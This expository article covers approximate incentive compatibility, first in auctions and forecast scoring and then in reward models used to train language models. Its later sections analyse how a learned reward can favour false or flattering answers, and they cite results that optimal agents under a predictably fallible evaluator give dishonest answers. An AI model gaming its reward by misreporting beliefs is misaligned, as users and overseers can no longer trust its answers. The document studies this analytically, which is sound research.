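# Approximate Incentive Compatibility and the Maximum Gain from Misreporting under a Learned Reward

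## Truthful reporting, incentive compatibility and learned rewards

A rule that rewards people or machines for what they report is incentive compatible when nobody can gain more by misreporting what they privately know or believe than by reporting it truthfully. The term comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions, votes and markets in which participants hold private information and pursue their own interests. Most rules in use lack this property, so researchers also measure how far a rule falls short of it. They use the largest gain that any misreport can bring over the truthful report, often written ε.

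The same question arises for large language models, because developers train many of them against a reward that another neural network computes. If an untruthful answer earns more reward than a truthful one, training pushes the model towards the untruthful answer. No published study appears to report ε by name for such a reward network. The evidence on language models comes from related work on auctions, rewards for stated confidence, attacks on reward models, and training experiments on bluffing and flattery.

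### Two auctions

Each bidder in an auction has a *type*, the private information that a truthful report would reveal. Here her type is her value for the item, meaning the most she would pay for it. Her *report* is her bid, and a *misreport* is any bid other than her value. Her reward is her value minus the price if she wins, and zero if she loses.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. Consider a bidder who values a painting at 100 when the best rival bid is 80. If she bids 100, she wins the painting for 80, a reward of 20. Any other bid above 80 earns the same reward, because her own bid does not affect the price she pays, and a bid below 80 earns nothing. If the best rival bid is 120 instead, bidding 100 earns nothing, and she could win only by bidding above 120, which would leave her 20 worse off. Truthful bidding is therefore best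 whatever the others do. Mechanism designers call this strict form of incentive compatibility *strategyproofness*. The survey *Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) gives several reasons for wanting it: bidders need not guess each other's bids, an adviser can tell a novice to bid her value, and economists can treat the bids as real valuations.

In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so a truthful bidder earns nothing even when she wins. *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) gives a small example in which values lie between 0 and 1. One bidder values the item at 1, and her only rival is equally likely to bid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. If she bids 1, she always wins and earns 0. If she bids just above 0.2, she wins a quarter of the time and earns about 0.8 when she does, for an average of about 0.2. If she bids just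 above 0.4, she wins half the time and earns about 0.6, for an average of about 0.3. The average is also about 0.3 for a bid just above 0.6, and about 0.2 for a bid just above 0.8. The most she can gain by misreporting is therefore about 0.3. A bidder with a lower value would gain less, so 0.3 is also the maximum gain across all values.

### Paying for stated probabilities

A language model answering a question resembles a forecaster more than a bidder, since its private information is a belief. Economists and meteorologists have long paid forecasters using *scoring rules*, which base the payment on the stated probability and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real probability maximises the expected payment, and strictly proper if no other statement achieves that maximum. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the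 idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and to John McCarthy, who first stated the general condition clearly in 1956.

Brier's rule penalizes a forecaster by the squared distance between her stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she says 70%, her penalty is 0.09 when it rains and 0.49 when it stays dry, so her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90%, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.81, and her expected penalty is 0.25. Exaggerating therefore raises her expected penalty by 0.04, and any other misreport would also raise it.

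The scoring rule guarantees that a forecaster maximizes expected payment by reporting honestly, because the payment depends on a record of whether it rained. If the payment depends instead on how much a reader liked the forecast, that guarantee no longer holds.

### How a reward model is trained and used

No one records an outcome in that sense for most of what people ask a language model, so developers use human judgment instead, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence, in which developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on human-written demonstrations. They then collect comparisons by showing an annotator two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better.

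In one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries, a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. They may have chosen it for its correctness, its length or its careful tone, and we cannot tell which from the label alone.

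From many such choices developers train a *reward model*. They usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to the choices:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

When two responses have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. The annotator picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88% of the time when it leads by two. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Scores are therefore meaningful only as differences between responses to the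 same prompt, and a gain from misreporting is such a difference.

Reinforcement learning is one of the two main uses of a finished reward model. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation adjusts the language model to raise the average score. The objective subtracts a penalty, with weight τ, for drifting away from the language model's starting behaviour. In the exact solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/τ), where r is the response's score. If an untruthful answer scores g points above a truthful one, its odds against the truthful one rise by a factor of e^(g/τ), which is about 7.4 when g is 1 and τ is 0.5. Actual training only approximates this solution.

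The other use, best-of-N selection, needs no further training. The language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger N makes a good response more likely to be among them. Liu and colleagues point out that it also raises the chance of including a response that scores well because of an error in the reward model.

### Why truthful answers need not score highest

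The terms used for auctions also apply here, where the type is the language model's belief about the question, the report is its answer, and the reward is the score. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, treats writing payoff rules as one way a party can change an interaction. A developer who trains a reward model writes the payoff rules for a single agent. Incentive compatibility then means that the agent does not benefit from gaming the reward.

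The training procedure does not guarantee that truthful reporting earns the highest reward. The reward model sees only the prompt and the response, not the belief behind the response, so two language models with opposite beliefs earn the same score for the same response to a prompt. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that an objective that depends only on behaviour cannot directly reward the answers an agent believes. Rewarding truth can still reward honesty indirectly, because if true answers always earn the reward, a model's best policy is to give the answer it believes is most likely to be true. But this requires an evaluator who makes no mistakes. Once a model can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, a dishonest answer may earn more. Mathematics and programming come closest to the ideal because a program can often check the result, but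 such checkers cover only questions with objectively verifiable answers.

Human annotators make predictable mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which some forms of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, grew stronger after training on preferences. The suspected cause in those studies was preference data that favoured responses affirming the user's stated view. According to the review, it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction drives the increase. An estimate of ε would be evidence only about the learned reward's role, because it describes the reward before any training against it.

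A reward model that predicts annotators' choices well can still have a large ε. Its accuracy is an average over the kinds of response annotators saw, but optimisation selects the highest-scoring responses, which may include kinds that were rare or absent in the comparisons. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot guarantee good behaviour after training. They cite repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated outputs that score well but that people judge to be poor.

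Some researchers in this field use "incentive compatible" for a different problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers work on mechanism design for feedback, in which the annotator, rather than the language model, might misreport her preferences to steer the finished model. Solving that problem would not make ε small for the language model, because an annotator may sincerely prefer the flattering answer.

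### From a yes-or-no test to a number

Let U(θ, m) be the expected reward of a party with type θ who reports m, and let U(θ, θ) be the expected reward of the same party when the report is truthful. A reward is ε-incentive compatible if

U(θ, m) ≤ U(θ, θ) + ε  for every type θ and every allowed report m.

The maximum gain is the smallest ε for which this holds. It is 0 for the second-price auction and 0.3 for the first-price example. Balcan and colleagues write γ for the same limit. They average over the other bidders' types and assume that those bidders report truthfully. Averaging over something else gives a different version of the maximum gain.

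Most mechanisms in use fail the exact test, in which ε is zero. The US Treasury began selling bills in 1929 in auctions where winners paid what they bid, which fail the test, as do the uniform-price auctions it uses now, in which all winners pay the same price. Several large exchanges for display advertising moved to first-price auctions, which also fail, in the late 2010s. Designers often have good reasons for such choices. The rules are easier to explain, and the best-known truthful auction for bundles of goods can require each bidder to work out a value for every possible bundle. Sometimes designers have no choice, because with three or more candidates, no voting rule short of a dictatorship is strategyproof. A learned reward is even less likely to pass. It would have to score the truthful report at least as high as every untruthful text, for every question and every belief, even though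 its scores also respond to wording, length and tone.

An exact test of strategyproofness is not very informative when almost every mechanism fails it. As Lubin and Parkes observe, a mechanism is not strategyproof if one agent can gain a small benefit from a deviation on one occasion. The exact test puts that mechanism in the same class as one in which everybody gains from lying all the time. Comparisons that ignore the size of the gain have limited use too. One approach calls a mechanism at least as manipulable as another if it is open to manipulation in every situation where the other is, but this leaves many pairs of mechanisms unranked. The maximum gain from misreporting is a number, so it can be used to rank any two rewards measured on the same scale. It can also be compared with the burden of manipulating, such as the effort of learning what others will do or of computing the best lie.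 If the maximum gain is smaller than that burden, lying leaves the agent worse off on balance.

### Where the relaxation came from

Approximate incentive compatibility predates its use in computer science. Lubin and Parkes credit John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite with introducing it in 1976, in a study of markets with many traders. In *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation* (1999, published in a journal in 2004), Schummer built a theory on the premise that players will not manipulate if they have little to gain from it. He measured the gain in goods because a threshold in utility would depend on which utility function was chosen to represent a player's preferences. In his setting, where two people divide two goods, the only rules that are both efficient and exactly strategyproof give everything to one person. Allowing even an arbitrarily small gain from manipulation admits a much larger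 class of rules.

By then computer scientists had reached the same relaxation from another direction. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which extends the second-price auction to many goods, is truthful only if the auctioneer finds the best possible allocation, and for large auctions that computation can be infeasible. Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2002), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, asked what happens when the auctioneer settles for an allocation within a factor 1 + δ of the best. (They write ε for this error.) A bidder's reward in this auction equals the total value of the chosen allocation minus a sum that her own bid cannot affect. The most that a lie can do for her is to correct the algorithm's error and steer it to the best allocation. If that allocation is worth V, she gains at most

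V − V/(1 + δ) = δ/(1 + δ) × V.

An error of 10% limits the liar's gain to about 9% of V. Reducing the error to 5% lowers the limit to just under 5% but roughly doubles the worst-case running time, so the auctioneer can improve incentives by using more computing time. Kothari and colleagues note that they have not bounded the effect of a manipulation on the efficiency of the outcome. They presented the work at a conference in June 2003 and published it in a journal in 2005.

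In *An Approximate Truthful Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions with Single Parameter Agents*, Archer, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004) design an auction that makes some of its decisions at random, and they limit the probability that the random draw makes a lie profitable. The paper is often cited as a source for ε-incentive compatibility, which instead limits how much a lie can gain. They credit that version to Schummer. A mechanism can meet one limit and fail the other. If a lie gains a penny on every draw, it satisfies a one-penny limit on size but fails any useful limit on probability. A lie that gains a fortune on one draw in a million easily satisfies the limit on probability, even though the gain on that draw exceeds almost any limit on size.

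## Worst-case, average and after-the-fact versions of the maximum gain

How much someone can gain by misreporting depends on what they know. A bidder who has seen her rival's bid can bid just above it, while one who hasn't must guess. The measured gain also depends on whether the analyst takes the worst case or averages over likely ones. Lubin and Parkes sort measures of approximate strategyproofness by these two factors. The same auction can have a maximum gain of 1 under one measure and 1/16 under another.

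### Four definitions

Let u(θ, m, o) be the reward of a party with type θ who reports m, when the other parties have types o and report them truthfully. The gain from the misreport is

g(θ, m, o) = u(θ, m, o) − u(θ, θ, o).

The versions differ in where they put the maximum and where they put the average, written E below. (If several parties face different rules, the analyst takes the largest result among them.)

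The *ex-post* version, Latin for "after the fact", supposes that the party knows everyone's type before choosing a report:

ε(ex-post) = max over θ, m and o of g(θ, m, o).

This formula doesn't use probabilities. A dominant-strategy version also allows the other parties to misreport. The two versions are the same in an ordinary auction, because a bidder's reward depends on the others' bids and not on their reasons for bidding.

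In the *ex-interim* version the party knows its own type but only the distribution of the others' types:

ε(ex-interim) = max over θ and m of E[g(θ, m, o)], averaging over o.

Balcan and colleagues mainly study this version. They also define a weaker *ex-ante* version, which averages over the party's own type as well:

ε(ex-ante) = max over m of E[g(θ, m, o)], averaging over θ and o.

Here the maximum comes before the average, so the same misreport applies to every type, and gains and losses can cancel. Suppose one misreport raises the score by a point for half the types and lowers the score by a point for the other half, while a second misreport does the reverse. If no other misreport gains anything, the ex-ante gain is zero, even though every type could gain a point by misreporting.

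Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, train neural networks to allocate goods and set prices, and they use a fourth version:

ε(expected ex-post) = E[max over m of g(θ, m, o)], averaging over θ and o.

Expected ex-post regret is a party's average gain from misreporting when it sees all the types and picks the best misreport for each case.

### One auction, several answers

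Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and one of them bids truthfully. The other would earn nothing by bidding truthfully, so their gain from a misreport equals what the misreport earns.

A bidder with value v who bids b wins with probability b and then earns v − b, so her average gain is b(v − b). Bidding half her value maximizes this at v²/4. For example, a bidder with value 0.4 can gain at most 0.04 on average. The ex-interim maximum gain is 0.25, reached by a bidder with value 1. The average of v²/4 over all values is 1/12, or about 0.083.

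The ex-ante figure is lower still. A bidder's value averages 1/2, so if she bids b regardless of her value, her average gain is b(1/2 − b). The best fixed bid is 1/4, which gains 1/16. Bidders with values below 1/4 lose from this bid because they sometimes win at a price above their value, and bidders with high values would prefer to bid more.

Now suppose the bidder sees the rival's bid w before choosing her own. If w is below her value v, she bids just above it and gains almost v − w. Otherwise she gains nothing. Her average gain over w is v²/2, twice what she could gain without seeing w. This average is 1/2 for a bidder with value 1, and 1/6 when also averaged over all values. In the worst case, her value is 1, the rival bids close to 0, and her gain approaches 1.

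| Version | Where the maximum and averages go | Gain in this auction |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-post | Maximum over everything | Approaches 1 |
| Ex-post, averaged over rivals | Best bid for each rival bid, then average over rivals, then the worst value | 1/2 |
| Ex-interim | Average over rivals, then the worst value and best bid | 1/4 |
| Expected ex-post | Best bid for each pair of values, then average over both | 1/6 |
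| Average interim | Best bid for each value, then average over values | 1/12 |
| Ex-ante | Average over both values, then the best fixed bid | 1/16 |

For any reward, the expected ex-post gain is at least as large as the average interim gain, because seeing the others' reports before choosing cannot make the best misreport worse. Between the ex-interim gain and the expected ex-post gain, either can be larger. The expected ex-post gain is larger if, for example, a party earns 1 when its report matches a hidden coin toss. No misreport gains anything on average, so the ex-interim gain is zero, but a party who saw the coin would gain 1 half the time.

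Lubin and Parkes find the ex-interim assumption about knowledge more plausible, since bidders rarely know each other's bids. They still consider ex-post measures useful, as these are easier to work with and give an upper limit on the interim ones. A bidder who learns afterwards that lying would have helped her may also think the auction unfair, even if she could not have known this when she bid.

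### What samples can estimate

An auctioneer seldom knows the distribution of bidders' values but may have a sample of them, which is enough to estimate the ex-interim version. The analyst chooses a bidder's value and misreport, averages the gain over rivals' values from the sample, and repeats this for other pairs. Balcan and colleagues prove limits on how far the largest of these averages can be from the true maximum. Dütting and colleagues also estimate their version from samples, but they need a separate search for the best misreport in each sampled case.

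The worst-case ex-post gain depends on which cases are possible, not on how often they occur. Suppose a rival almost always bids between 0.5 and 1 but bids 0 once in a million auctions. For a bidder with value 1, the ex-post maximum gain still approaches 1. An analyst with records of 1,000 auctions has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a bid of 0, and without one would estimate the gain at no more than 0.5. The ex-interim gain hardly changes, because such a rare bid can shift the average of a reward between 0 and 1 by at most a millionth. Balcan and colleagues leave the ex-post version out of their study for this reason.

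A worst-case limit has to come from the rules themselves, as in Kothari, Parkes and Suri's argument that a bidder who lies can gain no more than the auctioneer's computing error. A newer example is *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (2026), about a congested bottleneck whose users report the time slot they want. It defines ε as the largest cost saving over all users, types and reports. Under assumptions about scheduling costs and peak demand, it proves that a user who claims a neighbouring slot saves at most a constant times the square of the slot's width.

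### What an average hides

An average gain of 0.01 could mean that every type gains 0.01, or that one type in a hundred gains 1 and the rest gain nothing. The second pattern is more worrying for a learned reward. Suppose a reward model scores a false answer 10 points above the truthful one on one question in a thousand, and never scores a false answer higher on the others. The average gain is 0.01, but with a drift penalty of τ = 0.5, the exact solution for the trained model multiplies the odds of the false answer on that one question by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

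Only an average gain of exactly zero rules out profitable misreports. The best available gain is never negative, because a party can always report truthfully, so no losses can offset gains in the average. Dütting and colleagues rely on this when they train an auction towards zero average regret. They assume that the distribution covers every combination of values, and Lubin and Parkes note that gains are still possible in isolated cases of probability zero.

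The maximum has the opposite weakness, since one rare case can determine it. Lubin and Parkes suggest percentiles as a compromise. In the uniform first-price auction, a bidder who sees the rival's bid has a gain above t with probability (1 − t)²/2. Half the time she cannot gain at all. The 75th percentile is about 0.29 and the 95th about 0.68, against a maximum of 1. Lubin and Parkes think a rule with a negligible gain at the 75th percentile may be good enough in practice, because real bidders are not fully informed. They cite experiments on exchanges for bundles of goods, in which payment rules with a low gain at the 70th or 80th percentile also had equilibria close to truthful bidding. In 2012 they knew of no theory that explained the connection. A percentile ignores everything above it, so the reward model with one bad question in a thousand has a 99th percentile of zero.

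Another of Lubin and Parkes's measures covers only small lies and is defined as how fast the gain grows as a report moves away from the truth. The winner of a first-price auction who lowers her bid by a cent saves a cent, whereas in a second-price auction she saves nothing. They consider it suitable where participants adjust their reports little by little and see the results, as in a repeated auction.

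### Relative gains and gains in rank

All the figures so far are differences, so unlike ratios, they depend on the unit of reward. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026), which studies rules for combining voters' rankings into one, uses an *incentive ratio*, the largest factor by which a voter can multiply her utility by lying. When the truthful report earns nothing, this ratio can't distinguish small gains from large ones. In the first-price auction, it is infinite both for a bidder who can gain 0.04 and for one who can gain 0.25. According to the paper, voters with a truthful utility of zero matter because they have nothing to lose by lying.

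Ratios suit reward models even less, because only the differences between their scores have meaning. Adding 10 to scores of 2 and 3 changes their ratio from 1.5 to about 1.08 but leaves the difference at 1 point.

Voting raises a further problem because voters usually submit rankings, not utilities. Lubin and Parkes point out that if an analyst takes the worst case over all utility functions between 0 and 1 that fit a ranking, the maximum ex-post gain is 1 for every rule that isn't strategyproof. Even if a lie improves the outcome by only one place in a voter's ranking, some utility function makes that improvement worth almost 1. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) describes a measure by Campbell and Kelly that avoids this problem by counting the largest number of places in her own ranking by which a voter can improve the outcome by lying.

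### Rankings of manipulability

Some comparisons between rules don't measure the size of the gain from misreporting. *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2013) opens with a puzzling decision. In autumn 2009, after about 14,000 applicants to Chicago's selective high schools had submitted their preferences, officials abandoned the assignment rule and asked them to submit again under a new one, even though the new rule could also be manipulated.

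Under the old rule, each school first filled its seats from the applicants who had listed it first, in order of test score, and considered second choices only if seats remained. An applicant rejected by a very competitive first choice could find her second choice already full, even if her score would have earned her a seat there had she listed it first. The new rule took applicants in order of score and gave each one her highest-listed school that still had seats. Lying could still help an applicant because the list had room for only four schools, so filling it with schools that were out of reach was risky.

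Pathak and Sönmez call one rule more manipulable than another if it can be manipulated in every situation where the other can, and in at least one more. They prove that Chicago's old rule was more manipulable than its replacement. If applicants rank every school, the old rule is also at least as manipulable as any rule that meets the basic fairness condition that no applicant is rejected by her favourite school while it admits someone with a lower score or has an empty seat.

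This method needs neither a unit of gain nor a probability distribution. Measuring how often a rule is open to manipulation generally does require a distribution, as *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* and *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) both note. However, the method's ranking ignores the size of the gain. Lubin and Parkes think yes-or-no measures like this are probably too crude to guide the design of new rules, but useful for explaining reforms like Chicago's.

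For auctions, where gains can be measured in money, Pathak and Sönmez also define a stricter comparison. One rule is more manipulable than another in this sense if any bidder who can gain by lying under the second can gain at least as much, to within an arbitrarily small amount, under the first. When an auctioneer sells many identical units, the pay-as-bid auction is more manipulable in this strict sense than the uniform-price auction. Milton Friedman argued informally for uniform pricing of US Treasury securities on similar grounds around 1960.

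### Strategy-proofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, reach the same verdict on the two auctions by asking whether the gain disappears as the number of participants n grows. Let Uₙ(θ, m; F) be the average reward of a participant with type θ who reports m, when the other n − 1 reports are independent draws from a distribution F. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large if, for every F that gives each type some probability and for every ε above zero, there is a market size beyond which

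Uₙ(θ, m; F) ≤ Uₙ(θ, θ; F) + ε  for every θ and m.

This is the ex-interim condition with two changes. The gain has to vanish only in the limit, but it must vanish for every such distribution, so the designer need not know which one is correct. The market size required for a small gain may depend on F.

The uniform-price auction passes, although its ex-post gain does not shrink as the number of bidders grows. Suppose there are two units for each bidder, and every other bidder asks for two at $100 each. A bidder who also values two units at $100 each earns nothing if she is truthful, because she pays $100 for each. If she asks for only one, total demand falls one unit short of supply, the price drops to zero, and she gains $100. The gain is the same with ten bidders or a million, but she has to know exactly what the others will report. When their reports are uncertain in the way the definition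 requires, the chance that her own report moves the price tends to zero. Azevedo and Budish show that this influence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of bidders, so it roughly halves when the number of bidders quadruples.

In a pay-as-bid auction, a bidder can gain from misreporting even if she has no influence on the price. Suppose bids are in whole dollars and the lowest winning bid settles near $60. A bidder who values a unit at $100 can bid $61, still win, and pay $39 less than if she had bid truthfully. She needs only a rough idea of where the price will settle. A larger market does not reduce this gain and may make the price easier to predict.

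Evidence from real markets fits this distinction. Azevedo and Budish classify well-known mechanisms and find that all those with documented gaming in large markets, including pay-as-bid auctions and school-choice rules like Chicago's old one, fail their test. Of the mechanisms that pass, only one would also pass an ex-post version. The Wharton business school adopted a mechanism that passes to allocate course places, and told students in its training manual to report their true preferences because one student among 1,600 could not influence the prices.

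F must give every type some probability. Without this requirement, a bidder could believe that each rival would ask for two units at either $100 or $200, with equal chances. She could then still expect to push the price from $100 to zero by asking for only one. Azevedo and Budish exclude such beliefs because they require implausibly detailed knowledge of the other bids.

The test concerns a limit, so it doesn't measure the gain in an auction with a dozen bidders. It also can't distinguish between two rules that both fail it, which is why Pathak and Sönmez could not use it for Chicago. And it gives no reason to expect a small gain for a language model trained against a fixed reward model. The gain in a uniform-price auction shrinks because each bidder's report comes to have very little effect on the price, whereas a response's score depends only on that response and its prompt.

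## Defining the gain when the report is text and the reward is learned

A bidder who values a painting at 100 has one truthful bid, but a language model that believes Canberra is the capital of Australia can say so in a word, a paragraph or a table, and it can mislead in at least as many ways. To define the maximum gain for text, an analyst must therefore decide what the model believes, which truthful text is the baseline, which misreports count, and what units to use. Each decision can change the resulting gain, sometimes from large to zero.

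### The definition

Let x be a prompt that asks a question, and let b be the model's belief, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer s. Write r(y, s) for the reward that a text y earns when s is correct. A model that is unsure of the answer is also unsure of its reward, so what matters is the expected reward

R(y, b) = sum over s of b(s) × r(y, s).

Let T(x, b) be the set of texts that report the belief truthfully, and M(x, b) the set of allowed misreports. The gain from misreporting is

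G(x, b) = max over y in M(x, b) of R(y, b) − max over y in T(x, b) of R(y, b).

The maximum gain ε is the largest value of G over all prompts and beliefs, or zero if no value is positive.

Like the ex-interim version for auctions, this definition averages over what the party doesn't know. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 80% and Sydney 20%, and the reward is 2 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is 1.6 for answering "Canberra" and 0.4 for "Sydney", so the model does best by giving the answer it believes. Beliefs like this are wrong a fifth of the time, and in those cases the other answer would have earned 2 points more. Without the averaging, those 2 points would count as a gain from lying, even though the model didn't know the other answer was correct.

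A reward model gives each text a fixed score, r(x, y), without access to the correct answer. An analyst can estimate R for an uncertain model by averaging scores over many questions on which the model is about equally confident. If the model is almost certain and right, the gain is the highest score of any allowed misreport minus the highest score of any truthful text.

### What the model believes

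Auction theorists can compute the gain from misreporting for every value a bidder might have, so they don't need to ask bidders for their values. The same approach works for a reward model, which takes only text as input. The analyst can suppose that a language model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, collect texts that say so and texts that don't, and compare their scores. The supposed beliefs should be ones that a well-informed model could hold. A model that believed the capital was Sydney would score higher by saying "Canberra", but only because the reward model correctly favors the true answer.

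To measure how much a particular model could gain from misreporting, the analyst needs to know what the model believes but cannot observe this directly. One solution is to use questions with known answers that the model reliably gets right, and treat the correct answer as the model's belief. This excludes questions whose answers are hard to check, where annotators are also most likely to be wrong.

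The alternative is to ask the model what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a belief as the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to lie, provided the model answers related questions consistently. The benchmark asks the model the same factual question three times in neutral terms, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies conflict, the model is recorded as having no belief. Otherwise, the belief is compared with what the model says under pressure, for example when a prompt asks it to write a press statement for a company with something to hide.

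Evidence suggests that such answers capture the beliefs of strong models fairly well. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, including screening for kidney disease, requesting a probability in some questions and a decision in others. They inferred a single number from a model's responses to a case and used it to predict the model's other responses. For the best models, one stated probability retained over 90% of the predictive performance of the number inferred from all the other responses. A stated probability was a much poorer summary for weak models.

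Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's stated probability leaves out information the model has. They asked models for the probability of a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the probability contained all the model's relevant information, the diagnosis would not help an observer predict whether the patient had the condition. The diagnosis added information in all 16 combinations of model and task. On average, including it reduced the prediction error by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

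Two problems remain even for strong models. An elicited belief is a report, so a model that has learned to misreport may misreport its beliefs too, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate deception by a sophisticated model. Beliefs also change as a model reasons. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences in the line of reasoning. A mismatch between an answer in one conversation and a belief elicited in another may therefore reflect a change in belief rather than a misreport.

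### Rewarding truth and rewarding honesty

Rewarding true answers also encourages honest ones if the evaluator makes no mistakes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes this precise by calling an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most likely. Mechanism designers would call an honest answer in this sense a truthful report. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. If the referee is rewarded for every call that an infallible video review confirms, the best strategy is still to follow the linesmen. For sufficiently capable and informed agents, honest and truthful answers are the same.

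Now suppose that the evaluator is fallible and that the reward is 1 when the agent's answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent with an optimal policy is dishonest, because it gives the evaluator's answer even where it believes another. For example, if the evaluator accepts the wrong answer to some kind of question 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, a model that knows the right answer gains 0.4 in expected reward by giving the wrong one. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since an evaluator who misjudges a tenth of yes-or-no questions at random still accepts the right answer 90% of the time.

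The impossibility theorem applies even when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. For example, an agent might learn to label code as correct or faulty from the labels of an engineer who finds every bug in the training examples. The agent would earn full reward whether its goal was to give the label most likely to be true or the label the engineer would give. These goals lead to the same answers in training but different answers on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find. If a training method does not favour one agent over another when both perform equally well in training, it may therefore produce an agent with either goal, and feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee the honest one.

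In this second case the maximum gain is zero on every training question, yet the trained model may still be dishonest elsewhere. The theorem doesn't establish how likely that is. It also applies only to methods that are indifferent between equally capable agents, so a method that examined a model's internal workings might be able to favour the honest one. The paper also points out that an auctioneer hands over the item after every auction, whereas a deployed language model usually answers with no reward at stake, so its honesty depends on how its training generalizes.

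### Which truthful text to compare

Texts that make the same true claim can earn different scores. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the prompt asks for the capital of Italy, and "Rome" scores higher than "It is Rome" or "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". If an analyst compares a plain true answer with a polished false one, part of the difference comes from the polish. The definition avoids this by taking the best text on each side. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

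| Answer | Short | Detailed | Detailed, with headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| False | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The detailed false answer scores 1.3 points more than the short true one. But the best true answer scores 2.4 and the best false one 2.3, so a model that can write in any style gains nothing by lying. If a model's base policy almost never produces headings, its best true answer scores 2.0, and it can gain 0.3 by lying. Comparing only the true and false answers that the base policy is reasonably likely to write gives the possible gain for that model, at least early in training.

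The nearest precedent for this comparison is *RM-Bench* (2024), a test of reward models that compares better and worse responses across a three-by-three grid of styles. The diagonal compares responses in the same style, and one corner gives the worse response the more attractive style. The benchmark measures how often the better response scores higher. To estimate a gain, an analyst would also need the difference between the two scores.

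Both sides also need the same search budget, because a poor search for truthful texts can make the gain look larger than it is. Suppose true and false texts have identical bell-shaped distributions of scores, with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 1,000 false texts will score about 3.2 points above the mean, and the best of 10 true texts about 1.5. The analyst would report a gain of 1.7 points for a reward that doesn't favour lying. An auction doesn't have this problem because there is only one truthful bid, so the gain from any profitable misreport is a lower bound on the maximum gain. With text, equal budgets reduce the bias but don't remove it if high-scoring texts are harder to find on one side.

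### Which misreports to allow

Mechanism designers often assume that some lies are impossible. For instance, a job applicant may be able to hide a qualification but not forge one. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) treats this as a special case of costly misreporting, in which each misreport has a cost of either zero or infinity. For text, the analyst has to decide what counts as a misreport. Adding a category of misreports can raise the maximum gain but never lower it, if the truthful texts stay the same, so a value of ε is hard to interpret without a description of the misreports allowed.

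The narrowest definition of a misreport counts only statements that contradict the model's belief. Ren and colleagues use this definition, leaving out omissions and recording evasive answers separately. A broader definition would add overstated confidence, such as a model saying "definitely" when it is 60% sure.

Omissions are harder to define. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, discuss a well-known example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino that week. She replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. They argue that honest speech means cooperating with the listener in the purpose of the conversation, and that a speaker who says only what she believes can fail at this by saying too little. *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark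 on how people manipulate information, separates selective withholding (disclosing only some of the relevant facts) from evasion (avoiding the request).

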